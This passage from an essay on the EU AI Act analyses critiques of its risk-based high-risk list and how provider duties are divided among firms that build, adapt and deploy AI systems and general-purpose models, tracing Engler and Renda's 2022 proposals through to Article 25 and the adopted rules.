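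Ebers also finds little evidence behind the list in Annex III. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, while acknowledging that robust evidence of harm was scarce, and never explained how it had chosen the areas listed. This criticism partly concerns Renda's own work, since the 2021 study he led analysed the consultation on the White Paper. Ebers considers the list both too strict and too lax. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall within Annex III, so its provider has to show that it is harmless, while risky health software is left out if it is not a medical device. Bogucki and colleagues had already pointed out this gap in health, citing apps that track medication.

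Some rights advocates object to the method itself, including Hidvegi, who had served with Renda on the Commission's expert group. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue that the Act protects human rights less effectively because it moved away from the GDPR's rights-based approach. Ebers partly agrees, for two reasons. First, any violation of a fundamental right is unlawful, however small, so a scale of risk fits it badly. Second, risk analysis assesses risks to society as a whole, so it can overlook a grave wrong to one person. If benefits software rejects a woman because of her ethnicity, the rejection is unlawful even if the system's overall error rate is low.

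Renda and his co-authors wanted to keep the tiers and repair them, as Ebers did, but they also agreed with the rights advocates that individuals should have rights of their own. The adopted Act is no longer purely a system of risk tiers, because it includes a complaints procedure and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

The three positions still cannot all be right. Ebers proposes letting benefits outweigh risks throughout Annex III, which would include risks to rights, and that is unacceptable on the rights-based view. He can avoid the contradiction only by excluding rights from the weighing, and he concedes that risk regulation usually needs other rules beside it. He and Renda are closer on the remedy. Both want officials to adapt broad rules to particular uses, and Ebers points out that the Commission can already do much of this through guidelines and changes to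 Annex III. That would not satisfy Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta, because even with better-drawn tiers, the Act's main protections would still depend on how risky a system is.

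## Who is responsible when several firms build one system

Some firm has to be responsible for a high-risk AI system. Under product-safety law, that is normally the manufacturer, who finishes and checks a product before selling it. Bogucki and colleagues doubted in 2022 that this would work for AI, because an AI system may keep changing after sale and several organisations may build, adapt and use it. They also questioned whether the New Legislative Framework suited intangible products, especially software that is not part of a machine or a medical device.

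Renda also worried about change when speaking without Engler, in MOSTLY AI's podcast *Stop relying on the Brussels Effect*, from about 2022. He liked the proposal's broad coverage but complained that it "stops halfway" because it did not explain how regulators would keep up with a changing technology. The planned AI Board, with one member per country, reminded him of a meeting of the Council. He wanted to involve independent experts and sectoral regulators, as he and Engler both did, and called for something like the AI Alliance, a discussion forum created in 2018 that had attracted thousands of participants.

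Product law is less rigid than this criticism implies. Carmakers also buy parts from many suppliers, and under the New Legislative Framework a distributor who alters a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes over the manufacturer's duties. AI is a harder case because the last firm in the chain may be unable to examine what it has bought. Engler and Renda (2022) analysed this problem in detail in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

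### How the duties move

The Commission's proposal gave nearly all duties to two parties. The provider was in effect the last firm to develop or integrate a system before its sale or use, and it carried most of the burden. The user, now called the deployer, had much less to do. Under Article 28, a user, importer or distributor became the provider if it did any of the following:

- put its own name on the system and sold it;
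- changed the system's intended purpose;
- made another "substantial modification".

If a firm only rebranded a high-risk system, both that firm and the original provider had the full duties. If the firm changed the system's purpose or substantially modified it, the original provider no longer had those duties.

A modification was substantial if it changed the system's purpose or affected its compliance with the high-risk requirements. But the original provider was to specify in its conformity assessment which later changes would count as substantial. Engler and Renda saw that this gave sellers some say in when their customers became responsible. A company selling robotic arms that learn during use could count even minor changes as substantial and so pass its duties on to the factory that trains them.

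France, which chaired the Council's negotiations in early 2022, proposed deleting Article 28. A substantially modified system would then have counted as a new system, and the original developer would have remained the provider of the old version.

### Seven ways to build and sell a system

Engler and Renda distinguished seven common arrangements and discussed them at two expert workshops. The table shows who would have had the provider's duties under the 2021 proposal if the system was high-risk. In the table, "interface" means an application programming interface (API), through which a customer sends data to a model and receives the result without seeing the model.

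| Arrangement and example | Who has the provider's duties | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A firm builds a system for its own use (a warehouse company's software for assigning tasks) | That firm | Little, since one firm controls everything |
| A contractor builds a custom system for a client (a bank's fraud detection) | The client | The client may not understand the system, and developers can avoid the duties by working as contractors |
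| A firm sells access to a closed system through an app or interface (facial recognition) | The seller | Customers may put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use without being able to examine it |
| A vendor sells software with training code, and the customer adds the data (software for setting tuition fees) | Probably the vendor, possibly the customer | Neither can examine the whole system |
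| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning (robotic arms) | The vendor, unless the customer's data substantially modify the system | The vendor defines "substantial" in advance |
| One developer trains a model and another fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on its own data (an insurance chatbot) | The second developer if only its use is high-risk; otherwise the first and perhaps both | The answer depends on what the first developer calls a substantial modification |
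| A firm combines several other firms' systems (exam monitoring) | The firm that combines them | It needs information that the other firms hold |

Engler and Renda acknowledged that their list of arrangements was incomplete. OpenAI, for example, had begun to let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, which falls between two of the arrangements. Engler and Renda also left out firms that only collect data, because the proposal placed no direct duties on them.

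The tuition software shows how it can be unclear whether a vendor or its customer is responsible. The vendor writes the code and sells it without data. A college enters its student records, and the software trains a model on them and displays the results. The vendor seems to be the provider, but it could argue that it never sold an AI system, because the software could produce nothing until the college added data. It might also declare in its conformity assessment that adding data is a substantial modification, which would make the college the provider. Engler and Renda thought most vendors would avoid this because it would put customers off.

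Whichever firm is the provider, it cannot meet the provider's duties alone. The vendor never sees the college's records, so it cannot tell whether they are biased or how accurate the trained model is. The college can check the records, but it has little access to the vendor's code. The Act's high-risk list does not clearly cover setting tuition fees, but it does cover ranking applicants for admission, and a vendor could build software for that in the same way.

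The parliamentary committees' draft report of April 2022 offered a partial solution, which would have let the vendor transfer the duties on data to the customer by contract. Engler and Renda objected that this did not cover accuracy, robustness or transparency, which depend on code and data together. They wanted the Act to discourage this business model for high-risk uses by making clear that it was likely to lead to non-compliance. Vendors could instead offer software that customers can adjust much more, or build custom systems. Engler and Renda partly acknowledged the drawback for small businesses, which often rely on off-the-shelf software because it is cheaper.

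The responsible firm is easier to identify with exam-monitoring software. Suppose a company buys three models, one each for analysing video, sound and typing, and combines them to detect cheating. If none of the models was high-risk before, the company is the only provider. If the models were already high-risk, each developer must assess its own model and the company must assess the combination.

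The company may still lack the knowledge to do so. Suppose the video model loses track of some students' faces in poor light, and the company's software treats a missing face as a sign of cheating. The model's developer may know about this weakness but not how the software responds to a missing face. The company may not learn of the weakness until it has accused innocent students.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

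Engler and Renda divided the duties using the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi described in 1970. On their reading, responsibility should fall on whoever can most effectively identify a risk and act to reduce it. Many legislators wanted to place more duties on the original developers, arguing that these were often technology giants with more money and knowledge than their customers. Calabresi's test does not depend on size, so a large developer is the right choice only if it can avoid the harm at lower cost than the other firms.

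A developer can sometimes find a fault for less money than its customers would spend finding it themselves. If a test costs the developer €10,000 and each of its 50 customers would have to spend €5,000 to find the same fault, the developer should run the test, because the customers would spend €250,000 in total. But testing a video model alone would not reveal that another firm's software treats a missing face as cheating.

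Engler and Renda therefore split the test into two questions: at what stage is a risk easiest to detect, and who is best placed to reduce it? The developer may understand the model fully but know little about its eventual use, while the deployer can monitor the system and intervene but may not know how the model works. In that case no single firm is the cheapest cost avoider, so they recommended sharing information and dividing the duties according to who knows the model and who chooses the data.

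The principle then no longer settles who should do what, which depends on how much it costs the firms to cooperate. Engler and Renda left open whether the market alone would produce enough cooperation. If it did not, regulators could publish guidance on contracts, as Japan had done, or require developers to help their customers. The second option matters most for small firms, which can hardly negotiate special terms with a large AI company.

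### General-purpose models before ChatGPT

Engler and Renda published their paper two months before the release of ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. In July 2023 the Brussels think tank Bruegel argued in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that the draft needed revision because it had not anticipated ChatGPT. Engler and Renda had already pointed out that the developer of a general-purpose model would almost always escape the Act's duties, because the draft classified systems as high-risk by their intended purpose and such a model had none.

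In May 2022, the French presidency of the Council proposed closing this gap by applying many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might become part of a high-risk one. The proposal exempted small and medium-sized firms, as well as developers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless those developers had reason to expect misuse. Engler and Renda replied that almost any general-purpose model could end up in a high-risk system, and that no developer could foresee and assess every such use.

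Their description of the technology is out of date. They considered general-purpose models "highly limited to a select number of tasks" and noted that Google's language model PaLM could not recommend films. A single model can now write text, interpret images and operate other software. Such models often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

This progress strengthens their point that developers cannot foresee every use. It also strengthens the case for rules on the model itself, because one fault can now affect many more products. They expected buyers to retrain a model for each task, which would probably count as a substantial modification. But firms can now often adapt a model with written instructions alone, so a change of purpose is the more important trigger.

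Engler and Renda made three proposals for general-purpose models.

They wanted the Act to discourage firms from building high-risk systems on models they could reach only through an interface. Such a firm cannot inspect the model or change it beyond some fine-tuning, and it pays for each use, which makes extensive testing expensive. Lawmakers could require model developers to cooperate with these firms, even after the sale, or encourage developers to hand over the model itself with thorough documentation.

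But as they noted elsewhere in their paper, a developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model only if it controls the interface. Handing over the model lets the customer inspect it but gives up that control. They also overstated the limits on testing through an interface. They listed red teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, among the methods that an outside firm could hardly use that way, but outside testers now routinely do. Compulsory cooperation is the better of their two options because it gives the customer information without giving up the developer's control.

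Under the soft commitments, model developers would describe the uses they had planned for, name those they considered unsafe and suggest precautions. They could also sign a voluntary code of conduct and explain in it how to meet the principles of trustworthy AI when using the model. Engler and Renda suggested that the law might require the description of uses, so the label "soft" is slightly misleading. Their position on this point was milder than that of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the paper and later argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* against exempting these models from regulation.

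Engler and Renda would have exempted anyone who publishes a complete model under an open-source licence, leaving all duties with the firm that uses it in a high-risk system. Open release lets outsiders study and improve a model, and they feared that legal uncertainty would deter researchers from publishing. But the exemption fits badly with their own cheapest-cost-avoider principle. Users can't tell from a downloaded model what data went into it, and the developer can document that far more easily than they can reconstruct it. Engler and Renda called such documentation very valuable but did not make it a condition of the exemption.

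### From deadlock to the adopted rules

In its June 2023 position, Parliament placed duties on "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models, whatever their risk category, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI Act at risk* (2023). By mid-November, the Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed basic duties for all such models and stricter ones for those used at scale. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy called for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

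The three governments' plan resembles Engler and Renda's voluntary code, but Engler and Renda had also considered legal duties to inform and cooperate. Open Future, an organisation that works on open access to digital resources, rejected the plan in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. It argued that tiered duties would not put open-source developers at a structural disadvantage, which challenges the main reason for a full exemption.

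On 8 December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding duties. Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act* lists technical documentation, compliance with copyright law and summaries of training data as duties for all general-purpose models. Developers of the largest and most powerful models, those with "systemic" risks, must also evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker welcomed the deal as a whole but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

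In the adopted Act, Article 25 replaces Article 28. The same three actions make a firm the provider, and the Act now states that they include turning a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The original firm always stops being the provider, even if the new provider only rebrands the system, but it must give the new provider the necessary information, technical access and help. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

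Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. The exam-monitoring company could therefore insist on learning about the video model's weaknesses. The requirement only partly solves the problem of software sold without data. The vendor must open up its code as far as necessary if the college is the provider, but if the vendor is the provider, Article 25 does not clearly oblige the college to share its records. Legislators did not adopt the committees' idea of transferring the data duties by contract. The AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary contract terms, much like the Japanese guidance. These rules take effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties.

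Whether a change counts as a substantial modification still depends partly on the original provider. It counts only if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. Developers must give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. This is close to what Engler and Renda wanted, except that it is compulsory. A code of practice published in July 2025 includes a standard form for the documentation. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance in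 another way. The Act does not discourage access through an interface.

Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, normally becomes a provider of such a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few firms that adapt a large model for their own product will reach that threshold. A firm below it can still become the provider of a high-risk system if it gives the model a high-risk purpose.

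The Act gives open-source developers a narrower exemption than Engler and Renda proposed. If they publish a model's parameters and information about its design and use, they need not prepare the technical documentation. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which partly fills the gap in the 2022 proposal. The documentation exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act covers open-source AI systems, as opposed to models, only if they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties.

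### Renda on the negotiations and the final text

The published record contains little from Renda on foundation models during the 2023 negotiations. Euractiv wrote in its description of the June 2023 podcast that he would suggest improvements to the text, but the description does not include them. Euractiv also mentioned there that he was taking part in EU-US discussions of an AI code of conduct.

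In *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind*, Balland and Renda (2023) warned that European developers of large language models were struggling to find money, skills and computing power. They calculated that EU start-ups received 6% of global AI funding, compared with about 61% for American ones. The paper appeared on 15 November 2023, three days before France, Germany and Italy set out their position. The Future of Life Institute presumed that the three governments wanted to protect these European developers from regulation. Balland and Renda recommended investing in Europe's centres of AI research and connecting them. "Regulating is not enough", they wrote, but they took no position on what obligations should apply to foundation models.

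Eleven days after the deal, Renda said in Marketplace's *EU's tech regulatory framework protects its consumers, but can slow down innovation* (2023) that the Act avoided "some of the obvious mistakes", although legislators had taken too long. He thought how well it protected people would depend on its implementation and on how often the EU updated it. He also thought the United States had "gotten it quite right" with a presidential order that gave different tasks to different agencies. He said that approach was more flexible and better for innovation, but less protective of users' rights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

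In the same interview, Renda said that companies' claims when they launched frontier models (the most advanced ones) were at best partly true. He did not connect this to the new duties, but it is a reason to make documentation compulsory.

Renda's clearest comment on the adopted rules for these models came in July 2024. In *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, he called the AI Office "possibly the most powerful monitoring and enforcement body" for foundation models in the world and predicted that implementing the Act would be "far from easy". He also observed that many of the most powerful models had become less open, making products built on them harder to trust.

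In March 2025, Renda and four co-authors found in *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU* that American companies dominate the value chain for generative AI (Balland, Grabova et al., 2025). A European firm that builds a high-risk system on a generative AI model will therefore often depend on an American developer for the information it needs to comply.
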